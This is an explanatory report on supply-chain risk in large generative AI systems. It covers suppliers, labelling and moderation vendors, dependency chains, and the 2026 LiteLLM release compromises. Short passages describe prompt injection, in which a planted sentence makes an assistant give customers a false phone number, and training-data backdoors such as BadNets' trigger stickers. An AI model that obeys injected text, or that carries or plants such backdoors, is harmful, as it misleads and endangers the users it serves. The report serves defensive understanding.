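# Supply-chain risk in large generative AI systems: software dependencies, data labelling, content moderation and hidden vulnerabilities

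## What makes up the supply chain of a large generative AI system?

A large generative AI system is a product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, that produces new text, images or code at a user's request. It is built on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that the developer or others then adapt to many uses. The system's supply chain is all the outside people, firms, code, data, models and machines it depends on. Any supplier can leak what it holds or alter what it delivers, by accident or on purpose.

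A generative AI system includes other components besides its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so most organisations that want one buy or download the model and assemble the rest around it. The few developers that can afford to start from scratch also buy a great deal from outside suppliers.

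### Making and delivering a chatbot

Building a model begins with collecting data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists sources including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; pages gathered by OpenAI's own crawler; material from partners; and individual users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings. OpenAI also used private datasets from unnamed third parties and synthetic (machine-made) data, some of it from third parties' models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired. It does not name the private data suppliers either.

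Both companies published these summaries under the European Union's AI Act. In August 2026, the Dublin research group AIAL assessed 39 of them and counted 20 more as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The group could not tell which models some summaries covered. So an outsider can learn what kinds of organisation supply a model's data (web archives, publishers, data brokers, other model developers) but often not their names.

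The next stage is pretraining. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and each time the model makes a mistake, the training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own the machines and others rent them, so the suppliers are chipmakers and cloud companies. The programmers who maintain free training software such as PyTorch are also suppliers, although developers have no contract with them.

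Pretraining yields a base model with broad knowledge, but turning it into a usable assistant takes a lot of human labour. In data labelling, people write, rank or tag examples for the model to learn from. When they judge which of two or more answers is better, their recorded choices are called preference data, which the developer uses to reward the model for the sort of answer people chose. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). OpenAI had vendors and experienced professionals create examples of real office work. Synthetic data has begun to replace some of this labour.

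Developers filter for safety both before training and after release. Before training, they try to remove illegal material from the data, for instance by matching files against fingerprints of known illegal ones. After release, automatic classifiers check what users type and what the model answers. Some of what they flag goes to human reviewers, often at another company. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, which names the outside companies that handle its business customers' data, lists TaskUs as moderating content from the Philippines, Accenture as doing so from the United States, Canada and the Philippines, and Cinder as supplying the moderation platform. Filters can also be attacked. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) warns that whoever controls a filter could switch it off for chosen users while it appears normal to everyone else.

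The developer then packages the weights as very large files, in formats such as safetensors, GGUF and ONNX. Different teams usually handle different stages of development, and the files sit in storage between stages. The companies that rent out the storage and the people who write the packaging tools are suppliers at this step. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, a public repository such as Hugging Face becomes a supplier to everyone who downloads the model there.

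Hosting means running the finished model to answer requests. A company that does this for customers on its own machines is called an inference provider. In July 2026, OpenAI listed six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. Microsoft may process data in any of 23 countries.

In the last step, a software firm or the customer's own staff integrates the model into a product, such as a website or an office program. They commonly add a retrieval system, which searches the customer's documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the user's question. This adds a database supplier and often a second, smaller model that turns text into numbers so that it can be searched. Connectors to email or file storage add more companies, such as Merge, which handles an OpenAI customer's data only if that customer switches connectors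 on.

### Vendors and fourth parties

An organisation that buys a chat assistant has a contract with its vendor but not with the vendor's own vendors, which are the organisation's fourth parties. For example, Unstructured processes documents for other businesses, and in July 2026 its *Sub-Processor List* named Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the companies that handle personal data for some of its customers. Anthropic is a fourth party to those customers. Anthropic in turn uses several cloud companies, and a customer of Unstructured has to follow a link to Anthropic's list to find out which ones.

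These lists are the best public source on fourth parties. OpenAI's has nineteen outside companies on it. But the lists cover only companies that handle customer data, so a chipmaker, or a labelling firm that helped shape the model without seeing customers' messages, has no reason to appear on them.

### Two ways of dividing up the parts

Agencies from eight governments have agreed on a list of the components in the AI supply chain: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The list first appeared in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), which the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals-intelligence agency, issued alone in October of that year. Agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States joined when the Directorate revised the document in March 2026.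 The revision kept the same components but added advice, such as quarantining outside data before use.

The other scheme came out the same month in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the University of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). It has five layers, from chips at the bottom to the user's screen at the top. The table lists the agencies' components beside the nearest layers. The components come from the joint text that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) publishes under the Australian title.

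| Component in the eight-country guidance | What it covers | Nearest layer in Plexal and GCSCC's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Training datasets, and documents the system consults | AI core |
| Models | Trained weights and the files that package them | AI core, which also includes the training algorithm |
| Software | Development frameworks, libraries and other programs | Spread over compute infrastructure, deployment and integration |
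| Infrastructure and hardware | Processors, AI accelerator chips, their drivers and firmware | Hardware; compute infrastructure |
| Third-party services | Anything from rented data storage to running the whole system | No layer of its own |

The main difference is in the last row. The agencies treat an outside service as one more component, with its own risks. Plexal and GCSCC treat outsourcing as something that can happen at any layer and tends to hide the layers beneath it. For example, a company that rents a model over the internet cannot see the data or the machines behind it. The agencies' version is easier to turn into a checklist, but the layered version better shows how much of the supply chain can be hidden from the buyer in a single purchase.

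Plexal and GCSCC also identify eleven "grey zones", where control or accountability is split or unclear. One is data and annotation services, because errors in a contractor's labels are hard to trace once the labels have gone into a model. The others are free software packages, rented models, downloaded models, synthetic data, plug-ins for AI agents, build tools that fetch updates automatically, old or remote devices that nobody patches, training spread over many machines, joint projects between organisations, and AI tools that staff use without permission. In a survey for the project, 78% of respondents said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. That is about fourteen of eighteen people, from thirteen organisations that took an interest in the subject, so the figure is weak evidence about businesses in general.

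*Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the supply chain as a network, S = (C, D), where C is the set of components (computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications) and D is the set of dependencies between them. Including the dependencies shows how a fault spreads, which a list of components would not. A flaw in a dataset passes to every model trained on it, and then to every application built on those models. Faults can also start in hardware. Wang and colleagues cite a flaw, since fixed, in the management controllers of NVIDIA's DGX A100 servers that could have let an attacker install a lasting backdoor beneath all the software on the machine, including models and training data.

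### What a supplier's failure can damage

Confidentiality, one of three properties security specialists use to classify damage, means that only people entitled to see information can see it. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. It imitated a genuine component of PyTorch and breached confidentiality by stealing data about the computing environment of users who installed it.

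Integrity means that code, data and weights contain no unauthorised changes. Plexal and GCSCC cite the standard example from outside AI, the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose software is used by many governments and corporations. Intruders put malicious code into a software update, which spread it to thousands of networks.

Availability means the system works when people need it. In June 2026, customers lost access to two Anthropic models after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the models' documentation. Businesses that had built on those models had to find a replacement or wait, even though nothing had leaked or been tampered with.

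Participants in Plexal and GCSCC's workshop wanted to add fairness, explainability, robustness, reproducibility and accountability to these properties. Those additions matter for judging a model's quality, but the older properties are enough for the narrower question of what a supplier can do to its customer.

### Careless, attacked or hostile

People often confuse careless, attacked and hostile suppliers. A careless supplier leaves a weakness that somebody might use, such as storage settings that let too many employees overwrite a model's weights, but harm may never follow. An attacked supplier is a victim, and its customers suffer too. When SolarWinds was attacked, its customers installed the compromised update because it came from the real SolarWinds. A hostile supplier intends harm from the start, as did whoever uploaded the malicious torchtriton package.

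One incident can involve more than one of these. In the torchtriton case, a hostile uploader published a package that imitated a component of PyTorch, and the PyTorch project was a target. An employee who secretly alters weights is hostile, but the employer may be honest.

The distinction between careless, attacked and hostile suppliers matters because a customer's remedies differ. Security questionnaires and contract terms can improve a careless supplier. An honest supplier that is attacked has reason to warn its customers and help them clean up. A hostile supplier can lie in its answers to the questionnaire. A leak shows that a supplier was careless or attacked, but calling it hostile requires evidence of intent.

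Security exposure is the risk that a supplier's failure lets someone break into a system, change it or stop it. Privacy exposure is the risk that information about identifiable people reaches someone who should not have it. Geopolitical exposure is the risk that a state uses its power over a supplier to obtain data, alter a product or cut off service, so a supplier's country matters even if the supplier is honest and competent. Anthropic, for example, may by default route customers' traffic through selected countries in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia, and it stores the data in the United States. A European customer therefore has some geopolitical exposure to the US government even if Anthropic's security is flawless.

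### One imaginary chain

Suppose an insurer buys a chat assistant for its website from a software firm. The assistant sends every question to a foundation model, which its developer runs on a rented cloud. A year earlier, the developer ordered several thousand comparisons of answers about insurance claims from a data-labelling company, which passed part of the order to a subcontractor abroad. One of the subcontractor's employees reads two answers about a burst pipe and clicks on the better one. The developer uses her choice as preference data to adjust the model's weights, which affect the answers the insurer's customers receive. Four contracts connect the insurer to her employer, but the insurer has signed only the one with the software firm.

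## Are large generative systems more exposed than smaller machine-learning systems?

Large generative systems are usually more exposed to supply-chain risk than smaller machine-learning systems. They tend to have more suppliers, and their owners can check less of what those suppliers deliver. The difference is mostly one of degree, since nearly every supply-chain risk of a large system can also occur in a small one. Whether an organisation built or bought its system often matters more than the system's size.

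Wang and colleagues go further. They argue that older machine learning, in which a program learns one task from examples, had a much simpler supply chain than large language models (foundation models that generate text). They also argue that agents built on language models face security challenges that were "non-existent" before. They base these arguments on how the systems are built and do not measure any small systems for comparison, so it helps to work through two cases.

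### Two systems at one bank

Suppose a bank uses a classifier that scores each card payment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Eight of the bank's data scientists trained it on five million past payments, using free software on the bank's own servers. Each payment is a row of about thirty facts, such as the amount, time, merchant and country. The label on each row, fraud or not, comes from the bank's investigators and customers who disputed a charge.

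The bank also has an assistant that answers customers' questions. A software firm built it by renting a foundation model from OpenAI and connecting it to the bank's help pages. The bank and its numbers are imaginary, but the figures for OpenAI are the published ones.

| | Fraud classifier | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers | A server maker, a database company and the maintainers of a few dozen free packages | The software firm, OpenAI, up to nineteen companies that handle OpenAI's customers' data, and an unknown number of data, labelling and chip suppliers |
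| People with access to data or model | About thirty: data scientists, investigators and database administrators | Unknown, and spread over many companies |
| Training data the bank can inspect | All five million rows | None of the model's training data, only the bank's own help pages |
| Uses affected by one fault | One decision at one bank | Potentially every product that relies on the same model |

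The small system looks less exposed in this comparison because the bank trained it in-house on its own records. If the bank bought its fraud scores from an outside firm, it would see no more of that firm's data or staff than it sees of OpenAI's.

### Data too large to read

A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to read GPT-6 Astra's 10 trillion tokens of training text. Nobody reads all of the bank's five million rows either, but the bank can check them against its ledger. Every row should match a payment, and an analyst can write a short query to find the ones that don't. A developer using text from the web can filter out spam and known illegal images, but it has no comparable record for checking whether a stranger's blog post is honest.

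Outsiders also write some of the bank's data. When a thief tests stolen cards with tiny payments that nobody disputes, those payments enter the data labelled "not fraud". Both systems therefore learn partly from people who may be hostile, though to different degrees.

Size matters more for repair. If the bank finds a bad batch of rows, it can delete them and retrain the classifier in an evening. A foundation model's developer would have to repeat weeks of work on tens of thousands of chips, so it is more likely to patch the finished model without being sure that the patch will work. A huge dataset does not necessarily make poisoning harder, either. In 2025 experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed roughly constant as models grew.

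### Hired judgement

The people who judge a foundation model's answers often work for companies other than its developer. Appen, a data-labelling firm, has a reported workforce of over one million, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on how they treat workers. This figure indicates the industry's scale, but only a fraction of those people would work on any one project, so far fewer can see one developer's data.

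Small systems have long relied on hired labellers. The researchers who made ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the computer vision of the 2010s, hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to label it. By contrast, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that several foundation model companies said, for the previous year's index, that they used no human labour to create training data.

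A better distinction is whether anyone can tell that a label is wrong. The bank eventually learns whether most disputed payments were fraudulent. But when a worker prefers one of two polite answers about mortgages, there may be no fact that would prove the choice wrong, so a careless or dishonest worker is harder to catch. A small classifier that learns to spot "angry" emails has the same problem, so large and small systems again differ in degree.

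### Dependencies inside dependencies

A program that lists ten packages may install a hundred, because those packages need others. Models can also be built on a long series of earlier models, since a developer can fine-tune (train further for a narrower purpose) a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced both sorts of dependency for 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. The sample, taken on 18 July 2025, covered three years of applications in 36 categories, including chatbots and image generators. Nearly two thirds of the applications had 50 "likes" or fewer, so the findings apply more to demonstrations and small projects than to commercial products.

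To trace models, the researchers started with the 2,008 applications that named the models they used, 2,975 models in all. A crawler followed the fine-tuning links on each model's page to its ancestors and descendants until it had found 109,211 models. Of the models that applications used directly, 42.8% were fine-tuned versions of other models, and one chain of fine-tuning was 40 models deep.

Software libraries were easier to trace, because applications usually include a file that lists the packages they require. Ma and colleagues looked up what each package required, then what those packages required, and so on. The chains were most often seven packages deep, and the longest was fifteen.

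Datasets were much harder to trace. Only 308 applications mentioned one directly. The researchers used a language model to search the descriptions of applications and models for dataset names, then checked its findings by hand. They identified 2,406 datasets but found links to other datasets for only 68 of them, under 3%. The rest may well derive from other datasets without any record of it.

Ma and colleagues then collected known problems with each component.

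| Component | Number traced | Issues | Where the issues came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 3,859 | 50 | Users' posts on Hugging Face and GitHub |
| Models | 109,211 | 325 | Users' posts on Hugging Face and GitHub |
| Datasets | 2,474 | 18 | Users' posts on Hugging Face |
| Libraries | 8,862 | 1,229 | Public databases of software vulnerabilities |

They give the total as 1,555 issues, although the four counts add up to 1,622, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

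These counts measure exploitable flaws in libraries and problems reported in posts, not attacks. The reported problems come from 4,407 posts containing words such as "privacy" or "toxicity", of which 393 remained after a manual check. Some of these are mild. In one, a Llama model sometimes returned an empty answer, and ten of the eighteen dataset issues are failures to load the data properly. In a more serious case, a new user of a chat application run by Hugging Face found four conversations belonging to other people in the account's history.

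Security researchers have kept public registers of library flaws for decades, but no equivalent exists for models or datasets. The count of 18 dataset issues probably reflects how rarely anyone records them, so it also doesn't establish that libraries are the most dangerous component.

About half of the applications in the study (49%) relied on at least one library with a known vulnerability. Pillow, a general-purpose tool for handling images, had the most critical vulnerabilities, with 36. A small image classifier is as likely to use it as a chatbot is. LangChain was second, with 24. It connects language models to other software, so a fraud classifier has no use for it. Small models can also have long ancestries. GPT-2 and T5-small, both small enough to run on a laptop, belong to fine-tuning chains more than fifteen models deep.

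Ma and colleagues found that applications of generative models have deep dependencies. They did not trace any conventional systems, such as fraud classifiers, so we can't tell from their results how much the two differ. The dependencies of generative systems are probably deeper, because a large system needs everything a small one needs and more. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a critical flaw in the part of PyTorch that spreads training over many machines, which could have let an attacker run code on them. A bank that trains its fraud classifier on one server never runs that part of PyTorch.

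### Secrecy about training

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers each year on how much they disclose. In its latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues assessed thirteen companies with 100 yes-or-no questions. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

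That fall exaggerates the change, since 55 of the questions were new and many others were stricter. But companies did become less cooperative. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74% in 2024.

Companies did especially badly on data. On average they earned 31% of the points for explaining how they acquired it and 15% for describing its properties, such as its size and languages. Eight of the thirteen scored zero on properties. On acquisition, IBM scored 100%, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI zero. Labour has no separate score, but one of the twelve acquisition questions covers data workers' pay, location and protections.

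These scores are for models that were current in May 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their training summaries under the AI Act.

Developers are somewhat more secretive about larger models. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclosed least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. IBM, which scored 95 overall, estimated the cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading system costs. But Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to companies' own choices. Copyright lawsuits and fear of competitors discourage disclosure, while business customers may encourage it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources used to build their models. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee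 openness about its training. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored 32 and 26.

The bank doesn't publish its fraud data either, and shouldn't, but it knows what the data contains. Plexal and GCSCC similarly write that organisations that build AI internally may have greater oversight of their data and models than those that rent them. This is a reason to doubt that size explains why 78% of the people in their small survey reported limited or partial visibility. Plexal and GCSCC don't report separate results for generative and conventional systems. In the same survey, 28% of respondents, or about five of eighteen, said their organisation had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

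So buyers face secrecy whatever the size of the model, and a bank that buys a small fraud model may learn as little about it as about GPT-6 Astra. Size matters indirectly, because most organisations could build a fraud classifier if they wanted to see inside it, but very few could afford to build a leading foundation model.

### Many products resting on one model

A fault in the bank's classifier affects one kind of decision at one bank, whereas a fault in a foundation model can affect the bank's assistant, a hospital's note-taking program and a programmer's coding tool. The fault may look different in each.

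This reliance can be concentrated in a few models. Ma and colleagues traced 98,436 of the 109,211 models, or 90%, back to 161. Their method favours large families, because the crawler started from models that applications already used and then collected their descendants. A descendant also doesn't necessarily inherit every fault, since further training can weaken or remove one. Even so, anyone who corrupted one of those 161 models might reach hundreds or thousands of others.

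Smaller systems can also share a point of failure. If two hundred banks buy fraud scores from the same firm, one bad update reaches them all. Large generative systems differ here only in degree, but this is probably the most important difference between the two, because a foundation model does thousands of jobs instead of one.

### Data that acts as instructions

Prompt injection, in which text supplied as data acts as an instruction, is a better candidate for a difference in kind. A fraud classifier uses a merchant's name only to calculate a score, so the merchant can choose a name that happens to lower the score but can't use it to give the classifier instructions. The bank's assistant processes help pages as language, and if someone has inserted a sentence telling it to give customers a false phone number, it may do so. Anyone who supplies documents to the assistant may therefore also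 be able to give it instructions.

Wang and colleagues are right that conventional machine learning had little like this, but other software did. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in a survey of web security called *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched the main risks of language models to entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws. They put prompt injection next to older attacks in which a website or database treats a visitor's text as a command, although prompt injection also has a newer entry of its own. The supply-chain risks fit entirely into old categories, such as downloading code without checking that nobody has altered it. The categories are broad, so the fit is weak evidence that the risks haven't changed, but it does suggest that many of the old precautions still apply.

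### Small models from outside

The best evidence that small systems share these risks is *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg. They played the part of a dishonest outside company hired to train a customer's neural network, the type of model behind most modern image recognition. They added altered pictures with false labels to the training data, so that the network learned a hidden task as well as its proper one.

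The researchers first planted a backdoor in a small network that read handwritten digits, and then in one that recognised American street signs. The second network worked normally on ordinary signs, so a customer who tested it on clean pictures would have had no reason to suspect a problem. But it classified a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The researchers then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading a free model. The backdoor partly survived, and the sticker cut the new network's accuracy by about 25% on average.

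This was a laboratory demonstration, but it covered both outsourced training and downloaded models, five years before ChatGPT. Many small systems today start from a downloaded model because it saves time and data. If the bank's data scientists downloaded a small language model to help them interpret merchants' names, they would also take on whatever had been done to it before, and they might never find out what that was.

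Small teams can also be worse at security. In Ma and colleagues' sample, about 70% of the applications with vulnerable libraries could have reduced the risk by installing a fixed version that already existed. A large developer can pay people to install such fixes full time, and customers who rent its model benefit from their work.

How well large developers protect themselves is harder to establish. Eight of the thirteen companies in the transparency index disclosed how they try to prevent theft of their models' weights, but outsiders cannot judge from these disclosures whether the measures work. Wan and colleagues also cite an earlier check on sixteen companies that had promised the US government that they would protect their weights. Eleven had published nothing about that protection by the end of 2024. Large developers need stronger protection in any case, because they attract more capable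 attackers. The weights of a leading model are very valuable to rival companies and foreign governments, whereas a bank's stolen fraud classifier is useful mainly to people who want to defraud that bank.

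## How does tampered software reach the organisations that build and use AI?

Tampered software usually reaches an organisation as an ordinary update. An attacker steals the means to publish a new version of a trusted program, and users' computers download and run it automatically. Attackers did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a free program that many AI applications use to send requests to language models. Some downloaded model files are another route because they can contain commands as well as weights.

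### Registries, pipelines and tokens

Programmers share free software through package registries such as PyPI, which store ready-to-install copies. When a programmer installs LiteLLM, an installer downloads the newest version and its dependencies from PyPI. Docker Hub and similar registries offer images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

LiteLLM's programmers write and review their code on GitHub, a site for working on software together, and then publish a package built from it on PyPI. PyPI doesn't require the package to match the code on GitHub, so someone who can upload LiteLLM's package can add a file that no reviewer has seen.

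Most large projects publish through a build pipeline, a series of automatic steps that starts when someone changes the code or orders a release. A typical pipeline downloads the program's dependencies, tests the program, scans it for known flaws, packages it and uploads it. The upload requires a publishing token, a string of characters that works like a password, so anyone who copies the token can publish too.

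Organisations that use the package have their own pipelines, which rebuild their products and often download the dependencies again each time. These pipelines take the newest version unless they are configured otherwise. Version pinning means specifying an exact version, such as 1.82.6, which the pipeline uses until someone changes the number.

Pinning a version doesn't always guarantee the same code. PyPI doesn't let anyone replace a published file, but on GitHub and Docker Hub a version label, called a tag, can be moved to different code. Pinning the file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, is stricter.

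### March 2026: a scanner that could read the passwords

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language models in the same way. Companies often run it as a gateway. Their applications send requests to LiteLLM, which passes them on to OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon using keys it stores. Trend Micro, a security company, puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day. It is an attractive target because breaking into one LiteLLM server exposes the keys to every model account behind it (*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch users' forum).

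The March attack began at a different project, Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai, attackers stole an access token from the project about three weeks beforehand, through a badly configured workflow in its GitHub repository. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also moved 75 of the 76 tags on the component that other projects use to run Trivy in their pipelines. Even projects that had pinned one of those tags would have received the malicious code.

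LiteLLM hadn't pinned Trivy at all. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe two other weaknesses in its pipeline. Every step shared one environment, and that environment permanently held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries. As a result, Trivy, a scanner that only needed to read the code, could also read the tokens for publishing it.

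Dholakia and Jaff believe that the malicious Trivy took those tokens, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause. BoostSecurity, however, found a clean version of Trivy in the LiteLLM build logs it sampled. The connection to the Trivy attack is well supported, but the exact route is still uncertain.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, bypassing the company's pipeline. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. The code on GitHub contained nothing malicious, so anyone who compared it with the package would have found a difference. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, treats such a mismatch as a warning sign.

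LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers put malicious code in the gateway's server program in version 1.82.7. In 1.82.8 they also included a small file of a type that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even when someone opened a Python program unrelated to LiteLLM. The malware searched the computer for database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and any secrets stored in the computer's settings. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated one of LiteLLM's.

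A programming mistake in the malware exposed the attack. The malware started a new copy of Python, which read the same file and started another, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon investigated his frozen machine, found the file and published a warning, which spread within the hour.

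Reports differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them, which blocks downloads, after about 40 minutes. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's figure is probably right, since the company worked with PyPI on the removal and an outside analysis of PyPI's download records found that the versions were available for 46 minutes. LiteLLM still tells anyone who installed or upgraded it before 16:00 UTC that day to check whether they were affected, because PyPI did not fully delete the packages until then.

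*LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk, who did that outside analysis, counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions. The number of victims must be smaller, because one company's pipelines can download a package hundreds of times in a day, and many of the machines would have held nothing worth stealing. The security firm CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at about 2,500, but that figure is a reconstruction and includes any organisation that could have lost secrets, whether or not it did. Mercor, a data-labelling vendor, is one company that has connected a breach to the attack.

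On 27 March TeamPCP went on to publish malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for phone services. By then, according to Datadog Security Labs, the campaign had passed through Trivy, the JavaScript registry npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx. In these attacks, credentials stolen from one supplier give the attackers access to another. A firm that used LiteLLM in March therefore also relied on Trivy's security, even if nobody there had heard of Trivy.

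### October 2026: a key that nobody cancelled

Two days after the October attack, LiteLLM (2026) published its account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The cause was a mistake on 27 May, when someone added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to the company's code. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and identified the keys that needed revoking. But nobody revoked the master key, so it still worked for anyone who had copied it.

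On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform. There they found a GitHub token that the agents needed to propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights, although it could have been limited to the few needed for that purpose. It also bypassed two-factor authentication, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed that check.

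The attacker then ran short programs in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. They deleted the records of those runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release Pipeline* (2026). LiteLLM found that the attacker searched its other internal systems mainly for keys to paid AI models.

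The release came eleven days later. The attacker tried to make LiteLLM's pipeline take its code from a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by a hyphen. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the real owner's token to switch off the approval requirement.

LiteLLM also normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. Earlier that week, to publish bug fixes faster, the company had relaxed this rule so that any engineer could approve a release started by another. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM points out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule, though this would have left more obvious traces.

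| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker disables protections and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security firm Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
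| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

The package was therefore available for an hour and 44 minutes, which news reports round up to two hours. The images stayed available for longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It stole cloud credentials, private keys, browser data, the login files of AI coding tools and the keys stored in LiteLLM gateways. A companion program checked a GitHub page every hour for a server address and ran whatever code that server sent back (The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026)). An infected machine could therefore receive new malware long after the original package was gone from PyPI.

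Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 470 a minute, compared with about 1,000 a minute in March. The rate may have been lower because more users had pinned their versions by then, but LiteLLM's total downloads may also have changed.

The attacker's use of stolen Amazon credentials is better evidence of actual theft than the download count. According to Wiz, the attacker was testing them within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. This is typical of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts and leave the owners with the bill. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported five days after the attack that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. He also notes that Australian police have charged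 two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker has not been identified.

### What LiteLLM had changed in between

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, pinned tools in its pipeline, moved testing, scanning and publishing into separate environments, and began signing its Docker images. It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which lets a named pipeline publish releases using a new short-lived credential each time. With no permanent publishing token in the pipeline, a malicious scanner would have had much less to steal. Telnyx also adopted Trusted Publishing after its own attack.

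These measures protected the pipeline from outsiders, but in October the attacker controlled it. LiteLLM says its release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the release's origin would only have confirmed that it came from LiteLLM.

LiteLLM hadn't taken the same care in the rest of the company. In March, permanent publishing credentials were stored where a scanner could read them. Two months later, an owner's token was stored in an experimental tool whose master key was public. LiteLLM was attacked both times, and by its own account it had also been careless.

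LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in the March attack because the company builds it from pinned dependencies. In the October attack, the images tagged "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all contained the malware, so customers who chose the Docker image because it was safe in March could still have received it. Customers on the company's private enterprise release were not affected.

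LiteLLM has since begun revoking every token connected with its systems and has replaced its signing key. In November it switched to a signing method that doesn't need a stored key.

### Model files that run code

The LiteLLM malware was part of a program, and people expect programs to run. Whether a downloaded model is safe to open depends on its file format, even though it seems more like a document because its weights are only numbers.

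For years, developers usually stored PyTorch models in pickle, Python's own format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these instructions can call functions. A normal file calls functions that create a table and fill it with weights, but a malicious file can call one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

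A weight-only format has no such instruction. A safetensors file, for example, begins with a short header that gives the name, dimensions and position of each table of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program only copies those numbers into memory.

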